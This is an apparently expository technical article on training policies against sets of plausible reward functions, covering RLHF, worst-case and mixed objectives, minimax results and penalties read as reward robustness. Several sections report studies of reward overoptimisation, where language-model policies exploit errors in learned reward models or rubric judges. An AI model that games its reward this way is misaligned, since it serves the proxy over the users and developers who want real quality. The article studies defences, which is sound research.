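# Optimising a policy against a set of plausible reward functions: worst-case and mixed objectives, and what they guarantee

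## Policies, learned rewards and sets of plausible rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system to raise its scores. The rule that produces the scores is the reward function. This rule is easy to write for a board game, but nobody knows how to write it for "give this patient good advice", so developers learn a reward function from human judgments and train against that. The learned function is an estimate, and a system trained hard against it tends to exploit its errors. One response is to keep a set of reward functions that the evidence doesn't rule out, and train the system to do well under the least favourable of them, or to balance performance under that one against performance under the best guess.

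### Return is linear in the reward

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a distribution over starting states, probabilities p(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and its expected return is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

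J_r(π) = (1 − γ) E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) includes a factor of (1 − γ) in its definition. This factor only rescales the sum so that the weights on the time steps add up to one.

Now group the terms by state and action instead of by time. For each pair (s,a), take the probability that the policy is there at step 0, at step 1 and so on, discount each, add them up and multiply by (1 − γ). The result, d(s,a), is the policy's occupancy measure: the discounted frequency with which it visits that pair. The return is then

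J_r(π) = Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) = d·r

Suppose a policy spends 70% of its discounted time on a state-action pair with reward 1 and 30% on a pair with reward 4. Its return is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9. Revising the second reward down to 2 changes the return to 1.3. We can calculate this without running the policy again because the time shares, d, depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward. For a fixed policy, the return is therefore linear in the reward, so the return under the average of two reward functions is the average of the returns under each.

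Uncertainty about transitions is a harder problem than uncertainty about rewards, because d itself is then unknown. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, found that linear programming can handle the trade-off between best-guess and worst-case performance when only the rewards are uncertain. When transitions are also uncertain, the best trade-off may require a policy that remembers its history, and the problem is generally intractable. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that most of the literature on robust reinforcement learning nevertheless concerns transitions, observations, actions or outside disturbances. They attribute the neglect of rewards partly to the field's roots in robotics.

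### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of fitting a language model to people's preferences, and it is an MDP with one step. The state is a prompt x, the action is a whole response y, and the episode ends there. The occupancy measure reduces to the probability of the prompt times π(y|x). There are no unknown transitions to worry about. (A language model does write one token at a time, but the next state is just the text so far plus the new token.)

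Developers usually start from a model that they have already fine-tuned on example answers. This is the reference policy, π_ref. They sample two responses to each prompt and ask a person, or a model standing in for a person, which is better. Turning those choices into a reward takes an assumption about how choices arise, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

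Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with probability 73%, and one whose reward is higher by 2 with probability 88%. The reward model is typically a language model modified to output a single number. Training picks the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely, by minimising −Σ log σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ), where y⁺ is the preferred response in each pair and y⁻ the rejected one.

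That loss depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to all of those rewards leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. This is harmless with one reward model but causes problems with several. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, notes that stray offsets can make the members of an ensemble appear to disagree more than they do, and its training loss includes a term that pulls rewards towards zero.

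With a fitted reward r̂ in hand, the developers train the policy on

max over π of E_x[ E_(y∼π) r̂(x,y) − β KL(π‖π_ref) ]

The second term is the KL penalty. KL(π‖π_ref), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π shifts weight to responses that π_ref rarely produces. The problem has an exact solution:

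π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r̂(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If we call the right-hand side q and combine the terms of the objective for one prompt into a single logarithm, we get β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖q). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π = q, so q is the optimal policy.

The coefficient β controls how far the policy can move from π_ref to gain reward. Suppose π_ref produces two responses equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 1, the optimal policy picks the higher-reward response 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1. If the reward model ranked the pair wrongly, the policy is then almost certain to pick the worse response.

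Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since it sums over every possible response, so training moves towards the optimum through stochastic updates that depend on which responses are sampled. A policy-gradient method samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make each response more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually takes the baseline from a second network trained to predict reward, and it limits how much each update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use the second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives the i-th response the advantage (R_i − μ)/s, where R_i is its reward and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

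### Overoptimisation

In the failure that motivates this work, the learned reward typically keeps climbing during training while quality under the true reward rises, peaks and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and measured the gold score.

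They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing k for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

- k(a − b k) for best-of-n sampling,
- k(a − b log k) for reinforcement learning,

with constants a and b that depend on the size of the proxy and its data. The best-of-n curve peaks at k = a/2b and declines from there. Gao and colleagues guessed its shape from runs with n up to 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000, so it passed a real prediction test. Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped. The KL penalty did less than one might hope: in their setting it behaved like stopping early, with no better gold score at a given divergence, though they cautioned that this could depend on hyperparameters.

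If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, harder selection would still raise the gold reward on average, but by less than it raised the proxy reward. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain would be real. Gao and colleagues work through this case and conclude that simple noise can't explain why the gold score falls instead of just flattening. A likely cause is that the reward model learned from responses written by the starting policy, and training moves the policy towards responses unlike them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes a related argument, attributing the damage to the proxy's errors among high-reward responses, where average accuracy is a poor guide.

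Later work has found the same pattern as the 2022 experiment, which used models that are now small. Direct alignment methods skip the separate reward model. They invert the exact solution above and treat β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ), up to a constant for each prompt, as an implicit reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods' win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge. Collecting fresh comparisons on the current policy's own outputs helps, as one would expect if the shift in responses causes the problem. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of the whole cycle and found that overoptimisation shrank, though a small amount remained after all four rounds under every design they tried.

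Rubrics, where a language model checks a response against written criteria, have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on a separate benchmark with both the training judge and a stronger one. While the training judge's score kept rising to 72%, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On a science benchmark, it fell 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge is also imperfect, but a constant bias in its scores could not cause the decline. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapts small grid-based safety tests to language models, concludes that such failures follow from optimising a proxy with a capable model and don't depend on particular training choices.

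*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In its idealised model, with normally distributed rewards, M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Raising the budget much beyond log M therefore adds no achievable gain and risks overoptimisation. The experiments tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a five-hundredfold range over which √log M grows by a factor of only about 1.4. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy they barely distinguish √log M from log M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990). The experiments also selected or reweighted sampled responses without training a policy.

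### Building a set of plausible rewards

More data shrinks the errors in a learned reward slowly, and the alternative is to represent them. An uncertainty set R is a collection of reward functions that the designer treats as possibly correct. The nominal reward, r̂, is the designer's best guess, and the true reward, r*, is the unknown function that the designer wants to optimise. The definition of R does not guarantee that it contains r*, which depends on the data and on how the designer built the set.

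With language models, the most common set of plausible rewards is a finite ensemble of reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data with identical settings and changed only the random seed, which alters the initial values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. This is about the simplest way to make the models differ, and it is unclear how much of the real uncertainty it captures. A single shared network with several output heads takes less compute. Yan and colleagues use heads that each output a mean and a standard deviation, and for each response they take the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation as the nominal reward.

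A designer can also give the reward for each state and action (or each response) a lower and an upper bound. These intervals may come from a model, as an estimate plus or minus some multiple of its uncertainty, or from asking people. Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-Based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* starts from partial information about the reward and narrows the possibilities with bound queries, which are questions about whether a particular reward exceeds a particular number. Adding other linear constraints, such as "this outcome is worth at least twice that one", turns the box of intervals into a general polytope, a region with flat faces. Their *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* calls a problem with a partly specified reward an imprecise-reward MDP.

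If the reward is linear in known features, r(x,y) = θ·z(x,y), the natural set is an ellipsoid around the fitted parameters θ̂:

{ θ : (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ c² }

In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, z is a language model's internal representation of the prompt and response, and H is the sum of the outer products of the feature differences (z⁺ − z⁻) across all comparisons, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the comparisons varied a lot and wide where they hardly varied. A response with features z gets the uncertainty √(zᵀH⁻¹z), which is large when z points in one of the wide directions. The constant c sets the confidence level, and raising it gives a family of nested sets. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses similar nested sets, each with its own confidence level.

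The remaining construction is a ball, which contains every reward function within some distance ε of the nominal reward r̂, so the choice of distance matters. Liu and colleagues include every reward function that has a given correlation ρ with r̂, measured on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. After rescaling both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1, every member of the set lies at the same mean-square distance from r̂, 2 − 2ρ, so the set is strictly a shell rather than a solid ball. States that the reference policy never visits don't affect the correlation, so the set allows arbitrarily bad rewards there.

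*RewardUQ* compared the accuracy and calibration of several ensembles and the ellipsoid method, and none was consistently best. The size of the underlying model and whether it had already been trained as a reward model mattered more than the choice of method. The comparison did not include training policies, so it does not show which method leads to better ones.

### The two objectives

Given a set R, the worst-case objective is

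max over π of min over r in R of J_r(π)

In words: for each policy, find the reward function in the set under which it earns least, and choose the policy for which that lowest return is highest. The mixed objective keeps some weight on the best guess:

max over π of λ J_r̂(π) + (1 − λ) min over r in R of J_r(π), with λ between 0 and 1

At λ = 1 this is ordinary training on the nominal reward, and at λ = 0 it is the worst-case objective. Xu and Mannor introduced the trade-off for MDPs in 2006, and Yan and colleagues applied it to RLHF, where each return also includes the KL penalty. The penalty does not depend on the reward function, so one can subtract β KL(π‖π_ref) once from the whole objective.

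Both formulas take the minimum outside the expectation, so a single reward function applies to all of a policy's responses. This is the policy-level minimum. Many language-model experiments, including those of Coste and colleagues, put the minimum inside the expectation. They score each response by its lowest reward in the set and then average the scores, which gives E[ min over r in R of r(x,y) ]. This response-level minimum can use a different reward function for each response. Both versions are called worst-case optimisation, but they can favour different policies.

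## Exact results on the worst-case objective

The worst-case objective describes a zero-sum game. One player chooses a policy, an imaginary opponent then chooses a reward function from R, and the first player receives the return. The problem is much easier than it looks because the return, d·r, is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the occupancy measure d when the reward r is fixed, and in r when d is fixed.

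### Swapping the order of play

The return isn't linear in the policy itself, since changing an early action changes which states come later. It helps to let the first player choose d directly. A non-negative d is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies one flow constraint for each state s:

Σ_a d(s,a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ_(s′,a′) p(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′)

The left side is the share of time spent in s. The right side accounts for starting in s, with probability p₀(s), and for arriving there from an earlier state. These constraints are linear, so the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, K. Dividing d(s,a) by its sum over all actions in s recovers the policy.

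The minimax theorem then applies. If K and R are both convex (they contain every average of their members) and compact (closed and bounded), and the payoff is bilinear, then

max over d in K of min over r in R of d·r = min over r in R of max over d in K of d·r

On the left-hand side, the policy is chosen first and the opponent responds to it, while on the right-hand side the order is reversed. The order makes no difference here, although going second usually helps in a game. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) uses the theorem in this way for MDPs with uncertain rewards.

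A finite ensemble R of reward models isn't convex, but we can replace it with its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its members, without changing any policy's worst-case return. This is because a policy's return under a weighted average of the members is the same weighted average of its returns under each member, which can't be below the lowest of them. Using the hull can change the right-hand side, however, because the worst reward there may be a mixture that isn't in the original ensemble.

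A small example shows this. A prompt has three possible responses, and R contains two reward functions:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| r₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Always giving a or always giving b has a worst-case return of 0, while always giving c guarantees 0.4. Giving a and b with probability one half each earns 0.5 under both reward functions. This is the highest possible worst-case return, because the lower of a policy's two returns can't exceed their average, which is 0.5 − 0.1 p_c, where p_c is the probability of c. If the opponent chooses the even mixture of r₁ and r₂, the rewards for a, b and c are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so the best policy against it also earns 0.5. If the opponent had to choose first and could choose only r₁ or r₂, the best policy would earn 1.

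The optimal policy here has to randomise, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. Gadot and colleagues prove that some stationary policy is still optimal when R is convex and compact, because every history-dependent policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy.

A policy that is optimal for the worst case also doesn't have to randomise much. With m reward functions, the problem is a linear program: maximise t subject to t ≤ d·rᵢ for each i and the flow constraints. Some optimal solution has at most |S| + m − 1 non-zero entries in d, where |S| is the number of states. If the policy visits every state, each state needs at least one of these entries. That leaves at most m − 1 extra entries, so the policy randomises in at most m − 1 states. With five reward models, ten thousand prompts and no KL penalty, some optimal policy gives a fixed answer to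 all but at most four prompts. It hedges mostly by favouring different reward models' preferred answers on different prompts.

A policy that maximises the worst-case return is also optimal for the worst-case mixture of the reward functions, but a policy can be optimal for that mixture without maximising the worst-case return. For example, if the mixture assigns rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 to three possible answers, always giving the first answer is optimal for the mixture, yet its worst-case return is 0. Finding the worst-case mixture and training on it is therefore not enough in general.

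The KL penalty repairs this, because it makes the optimum for any given reward unique. The minimax theorem still holds with the penalty included, and the exact solution from the previous section then gives the worst-case policy as

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(x,y) / β ) / Z_w(x)

with one set of weights w for all prompts. The weights are those that minimise β E_x[log Z_w(x)], which is a convex function of w. So in principle, the policy-level minimum over an ensemble of m reward models comes down to finding m weights for an average. In the example, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equally often, the weights are one half each and the policy gives a, b and c with probabilities 42%, 42% and 16%.

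If r* lies in the hull of R, every policy's true return is at least its worst-case return. Maximising the worst-case objective gives the policy with the highest such lower bound. This does not guarantee that the true return rises during training, or that it ends up above that of the reference policy. The bound itself is not guaranteed if r* lies outside the hull.

### The minimum inside the expectation

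The response-level minimum is never higher than the policy-level one. To see this, take any reward function r′ in R. For each prompt and response,

min over r in R of r(x,y) ≤ r′(x,y)

Averaging both sides over the policy's responses gives E[min r] ≤ E[r′]. This holds for every r′ in R, including the one with the lowest average, so

E[ min over r in R of r(x,y) ] ≤ min over r in R of E[ r(x,y) ]

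With a finite ensemble, the two sides are equal only if a single member gives the lowest score to every response the policy produces.

In the example, the response-level scores are 0 for a, 0 for b and 0.4 for c. The best policy under these scores always gives c. The even mixture of a and b scores 0, although every reward function in the set gives it at least 0.5. With the same KL penalty as before, the probability of c is 96%, compared with 16% under the policy-level minimum.

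Which answer is better depends on what the designer is worried about. If r₁ is correct, the even mixture gives half the users a worthless response. Always giving c avoids that but has a lower average reward. The response-level minimum is a reasonable choice when one bad response does serious damage, because it doesn't let good responses elsewhere offset a bad one. But it does this by assuming a combination of errors that no member of the ensemble exhibits.

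A response-level score is also easier to use in practice, because it can be computed from a single response and used in PPO or GRPO as if it came from a single reward model. The policy-level minimum requires estimating every member's average return to identify the lowest.

Both minima depend on each reward function's zero point, which comparison data do not determine. Adding 1 to all three rewards under r₁ makes r₂ the lower reward function for every policy, so both versions of the objective choose b. A designer must therefore fix the zero points before taking a minimum, for instance by setting the reference policy's average reward to zero under every reward function. The policy-level minimum is less sensitive to the zero points because it depends only on each reward function's average offset across prompts, whereas the response-level minimum depends on the offset at each prompt.

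### Rectangular and coupled sets

The response-level minimum equals the policy-level minimum over a larger set, which contains every reward function we can build by taking the value for each response from any member of R. In the example, the larger set adds (0, 0, 0.4), which is the worst case for every policy, and (1, 1, 0.4).

A set with this structure, where the opponent can choose independently for each state and action, is (s,a)-rectangular. In an s-rectangular set, the opponent chooses independently for each state but not for each action within it. In a coupled set, the choices in different states depend on each other. An ensemble under the policy-level minimum is coupled because the opponent must use the same reward model (or the same mixture) for every state and action.

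Coupled and s-rectangular sets differ only when there is more than one state. Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, both with the rewards in the table. A policy that answers a to the first and b to the second earns 0.5 under either reward function. With an s-rectangular set, the opponent can use r₂ for the first prompt and r₁ for the second, and the same policy earns 0. The best worst-case policy then randomises at each prompt separately.

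Rectangular sets are popular because they suit dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it. The robust version takes the worst reward at each state, which is correct only if the rewards at different states can be chosen independently. Gadot and colleagues prove that applying this recursion to a coupled set gives the value for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. This value is still a valid lower bound, but it can be far too pessimistic when there are many states.

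Coupling can make robust MDPs hard to solve. Gadot and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem that robust MDPs with general uncertainty sets are NP-hard, meaning that probably no efficient algorithm solves all of them. The problem is easier when the rewards are uncertain but the transitions are known. The worst-case return is then a minimum of linear functions of d, so it is concave, and maximising it over K is a convex problem that is tractable whenever the worst reward for a given d is easy to find. For an ensemble, it is the linear program described earlier. With coupling, the solver still has to handle the whole occupancy measure at once. Nobody can write down the occupancy measure of a language model, so the choice there is between the response-level shortcut and noisy gradient methods.

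To measure what the shortcut loses, Gadot and colleagues generated a small MDP and trained policies for a coupled set and an s-rectangular set, each over a range of radii. They then drew 1,000 reward functions from a Gaussian distribution with correlated errors and averaged the worst 5% of returns. This average was higher for the coupled set, and it was less sensitive to the choice of radius. That result is expected when the test errors are themselves correlated across states, so the experiment is more an illustration than a test of the coupled set's advantage.

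### Balls around the nominal reward

When R is a ball, the worst reward has an exact formula. Let R contain every r with ‖r − r̂‖ ≤ δ for some norm, and write r = r̂ + u. Then

min over r in R of d·r = d·r̂ + min over ‖u‖ ≤ δ of d·u = d·r̂ − δ‖d‖*

Here ‖d‖* is the dual norm, which is by definition the largest value of d·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The last step uses only the symmetry of the ball. Worst-case optimisation over a ball is therefore ordinary reward maximisation with a penalty on the occupancy measure, and the form of the penalty depends on how we measure distance:

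| What δ limits | Penalty | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The largest single error | δ | None, since every policy pays the same |
| The square root of the sum of squared errors | δ √(Σ d(s,a)²) | Spreads visits over states and actions |
| The sum of absolute errors | δ max d(s,a) | Reduces the most frequent state-action pair |

In the first row, every reward could be wrong by up to δ, independently of the rest. The nominal policy remains optimal in the worst case because every policy's return falls by δ. Planning for the worst case affects behaviour only when the possible error differs between policies. For example, with a separate error limit δ(s,a) for each state-action pair, the worst case subtracts δ(s,a) from each nominal reward, which steers the policy away from uncertain choices.

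For the second row, take two responses with nominal rewards 1 and 0.9, and δ = 0.5. Always giving the better response has a worst-case return of 0.5. The optimal policy gives it with probability 4/7 and the other with probability 3/7. This policy has norm 5/7, so its worst-case return is 0.957 − 0.357 = 0.6. The opponent's best choice lowers each response's reward in proportion to its probability, by 0.4 and 0.3, which leaves both at 0.6. In such games generally, the worst-case reward function at the optimum gives equal reward to every option the policy uses.

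Gadot and colleagues prove the identity for all L_p norms and build a training method on it. At each step, the method computes the worst reward for the current policy, holds it fixed and takes an ordinary policy-gradient step. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the worst-case return is smooth, and the gap to the best policy after k steps is at most a constant divided by k. This matches the rate for ordinary MDPs, but the constant is much larger. In their comparison, the bound on the number of steps for p = 2 grows as (|S||A|)^2.5 |A|, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, while the bound without robustness grows as |S||A|.

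The theorem also requires exact gradients and excludes p = 1, the case most relevant to language models, which the paper leaves open. At p = 1 the penalty is a maximum, which has kinks where two state-action pairs tie. The minimum over an ensemble has the same kind of kink wherever two reward models tie for lowest, and the optimal policy in the three-response example is exactly at one.

For larger problems, Gadot and colleagues estimate the visit frequencies with a neural network and add the penalty to PPO. They tested the method on two simulated control tasks, a car on a hill and a four-legged robot, with a penalised zone whose extent changed between training and testing. Across ten random seeds, it beat both plain PPO and training on randomly varied rewards when the zone changed a lot. It also beat plain PPO when the reward did not change. They note that regularisation can also improve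 average performance, so robustness to the reward may not explain the whole gain.

Two other balls are closer to what reward learning produces. The first limits the mean-square error on the reference policy's own behaviour: E_ref[(r − r̂)²] ≤ δ². This is a weighted version of the second row, and the penalty is

δ √( Σ d(s,a)² / d_ref(s,a) )

where d_ref is the reference policy's occupancy measure. A policy that always gives a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time pays 10δ. If the reference policy gives it one time in a million, the price is 1,000δ.

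The other is the ellipsoid around the fitted parameters θ̂ of a linear reward. If z̄ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, the policy-level worst case is

θ̂·z̄ − c √(z̄ᵀH⁻¹z̄)

The response-level version instead subtracts the average of c √(zᵀH⁻¹z) over individual responses. This penalty is at least as large, because errors in opposite directions can no longer cancel.

### Regularisation as reward robustness

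Reinforcement learning practitioners often add penalties to their objectives, usually to keep a policy random enough to explore or close to a reference. A ball of rewards turns into a penalty, and several papers show that these familiar penalties also correspond to sets of rewards.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, show that for any s-rectangular set of perturbations around r̂, a policy's worst-case value equals its value under r̂ minus a penalty at each state. The penalty is the largest expected loss that the permitted perturbations can cause at that state. For a Euclidean ball of radius α at each state, it is α times the norm of the action probabilities. On a 5 × 5 grid world with both rewards and transitions uncertain, evaluating one policy took 54.8 seconds when they solved the worst-case minimisation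 at every step and 0.02 seconds when they used the penalty.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, go the other way, from the penalty to the set. Their result for the KL penalty matters most here, because it covers standard RLHF. Let Δ(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − r(x,y) be the amount by which the nominal reward overrates a response. The set contains every r for which, at each prompt,

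E_(y∼π_ref)[ exp( Δ(x,y)/β ) ] ≤ 1

The proof is short. For any such Δ, Jensen's inequality gives

E_π[ Δ/β − log(π/π_ref) ] ≤ log E_π[ exp(Δ/β) π_ref/π ] ≤ 0

so the policy's expected loss E_π[Δ] is at most β KL(π‖π_ref). The choice Δ = β log(π/π_ref) satisfies the constraint and reaches that limit. The lowest return over the set is therefore exactly the nominal return minus the KL penalty. In this sense, anyone who trains a language model with a KL penalty is already doing worst-case optimisation, over a fixed set that is s-rectangular.

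Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that the optimal policy for any concave objective on occupancy measures is also optimal for a worst-case reward. A regularised policy therefore always maximises some reward in the ordinary sense. But with a KL penalty, the worst-case reward makes all actions equally good. For example, if two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, β = 1, and the reference policy gives each response equally often, the worst-case reward is 0.62 for both, and every policy is optimal for it.

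The floor holds but can be low. In the same example, the set contains a reward function that assigns 0.31 to the first response and 10 to the second. The trained policy produces the first response 73% of the time, so its expected reward under this function is about 2.9. That is well above its floor of 0.62 but below the reference policy's expected reward of about 5.2. The gold score in an overoptimisation experiment can therefore fall a long way even when the gold reward belongs to the set.

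A penalty also doesn't correspond to a unique set of reward functions. For the same KL penalty, Derman and colleagues give intervals in which the reward of a response can fall as low as r̂ − β log(π/π_ref). These intervals depend on the policy, so each policy is evaluated against a different set, and the intervals don't describe a fixed uncertainty about r*. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, also use a policy-dependent set for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for random behaviour.

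With a finite number of actions, the entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty towards the uniform policy only by a constant, so both lead to the same optimal policy. But Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the constant completely changes the set of reward functions. With the entropy version, the worst-case reward is never below the original one, so the policy is "robust" only to increases, and the set doesn't include the original reward. They therefore recommend the KL version for analysis. I think this shows more generally that one can't tell which reward errors a regularised algorithm protects against just by looking at the algorithm.

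The earlier paper *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of reward functions, there is a single reward function whose maximum-entropy policy solves the worst-case problem. That reward function is log π_w(a|s), where π_w is the policy that solves the worst-case problem, so finding it requires solving the original problem first.

### Do these sets resemble real reward-model errors?

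The Euclidean ball and the entropy bonus both penalise concentration, regardless of where the training data were. Each applies the same penalty whether a policy settles on a response that people have rated thousands of times or on one unlike anything in the data. This suits learned rewards poorly, because their errors grow as the policy moves away from the responses used to train them.

The KL set does better because it permits larger errors on responses that the reference policy rarely gives, but these errors are still surprisingly small. If π_ref gives a response with probability q, the set only allows r̂ to overrate it by at most β log(1/q). With β = 0.1 and q equal to one in a billion, that limit is about 2.1. If the reward model actually overrates the response by 5, a policy can put all its probability on that response, incur a penalty of about 2.1, and still score higher on the training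 objective.

For the mean-square ball, by contrast, the permitted error grows as 1/√q. A low average error on reference responses supports only the mean-square ball. The KL set also needs the average of exp(Δ/β) to be finite, so large overestimates must be exponentially rare, which isn't guaranteed for a neural network. The average can exceed 1 because a constant shift in r̂ doesn't affect the optimal policy, but a larger average lowers the floor.

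The KL set is also rectangular, meaning that the errors at one prompt can be unrelated to the errors at the next. This is a poor match for a reward model that overrates long answers, since it will probably do so on thousands of prompts. An ensemble with a policy-level minimum has the right structure for such errors, provided that at least one member lacks the fault.

This condition is hard to meet when all the members learn from the same labels. Yan and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with domain experts only about 70% of the time, and AI annotators about 64%. Any systematic part of that disagreement will tend to appear in every member, and so in every weighted average of them. Yan and colleagues also tested an ideal annotator, which makes no labelling errors, on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, and the learned reward was still far from correct. They attribute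 the remaining error to gaps in the data and disturbances in training. Training members from different random seeds may expose some of the error caused by disturbances, but it adds no data to fill the gaps.

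## The weighted sum of nominal and worst-case return

A policy trained only for the worst case in an uncertainty set is cautious in the wrong places when the set poorly matches the real errors in the reward. Xu and Mannor gave four reasons against relying on the worst case alone. The policy may be mediocre under every reward function in the set. Its quality depends on the exact boundary of the set, which designers often choose ad hoc. The nominal reward may be close to the true one, in which case the nominal return is useful evidence that pure worst-case planning ignores. Finally, maximising either the nominal or the worst-case return can greatly reduce the other, while a policy slightly below both maxima may do well on both.

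They proposed the mixed objective λP(π) + (1 − λ)W(π), where P(π) is the nominal return and W(π) is the worst-case return. They believed it was the first attempt to deal with excessive caution in robust MDPs.

### The trade-off curve

Plot each policy as a point, with its nominal return on one axis and its worst-case return on the other. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy is better on one axis and at least as good on the other. Xu and Mannor state that every Pareto-efficient policy maximises the mixed objective for some λ from 0 to 1. Conversely, every policy that maximises it is Pareto efficient, provided that λ is strictly between 0 and 1. (They define an efficient policy as one with the highest nominal return among policies with a certain worst-case return. This has to mean "at least" that worst-case return. Otherwise a policy that is bad on both counts could qualify just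 because no other policy has the same low worst case.)

The first claim holds because P is linear in the occupancy measure and W is concave. Averaging the occupancy measures of two policies gives a policy that does at least as well on both axes as the average of the two original policies, so the upper-right edge of the plot never curves inward. For any point on that edge, a straight line therefore touches the edge there without crossing it, and the slope of the line gives λ. The converse holds when both weights are positive, because a policy that was better on one axis and no worse on the other would have a higher weighted sum.

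At λ = 0 the converse fails. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two models of the environment, in which one policy earns 1 under both and another earns 1 under the first and 2 under the second. Both policies have a worst case of 1, so the worst-case objective scores them equally, although the second policy is better. Any positive λ breaks this kind of tie if the nominal returns differ. But the mixed objective still scores two policies equally if they have the same nominal return and the same worst-case return, even when one of them does better under some third reward function.

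A fixed weighted average of all the reward functions doesn't have this problem. Grand-Clément proves that, when the transitions are the same under every reward function, positive weights always produce a policy that no other policy can improve on under one reward function without doing worse under another. Every such policy can also be produced by some choice of positive weights. Training on the averaged reward also means solving an ordinary MDP. But the average doesn't guarantee a minimum return under each reward function. In the three-response example, a policy can be optimal for the equally weighted average and still earn 0 under one of the reward functions.

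### Solving for every λ at once

Xu and Mannor's method computes an optimal policy for every value of λ, so that the decision maker can see the whole trade-off curve and choose a point on it instead of guessing λ.

They assume that the uncertainty set is a polytope for each state and that the rewards in different states can vary independently. For a problem that ends after a fixed number of steps, let c_t(s) be the best mixed value that any policy can achieve from state s at step t. Then

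c_t(s) = max over q of { λ Σ_a q(a) r̂(s,a) + (1 − λ) min over r_s in R_s of Σ_a q(a) r_s(a) + Σ_(a,s′) q(a) p(s′|s,a) c_(t+1)(s′) }

where q gives the probability of each action in s, and R_s is the set of possible rewards there. Calculation starts at the last step, where the future value is zero, and moves backwards. A single number, c_(t+1)(s′), is enough to describe the future because the nominal return and the worst-case return use the same transition probabilities.

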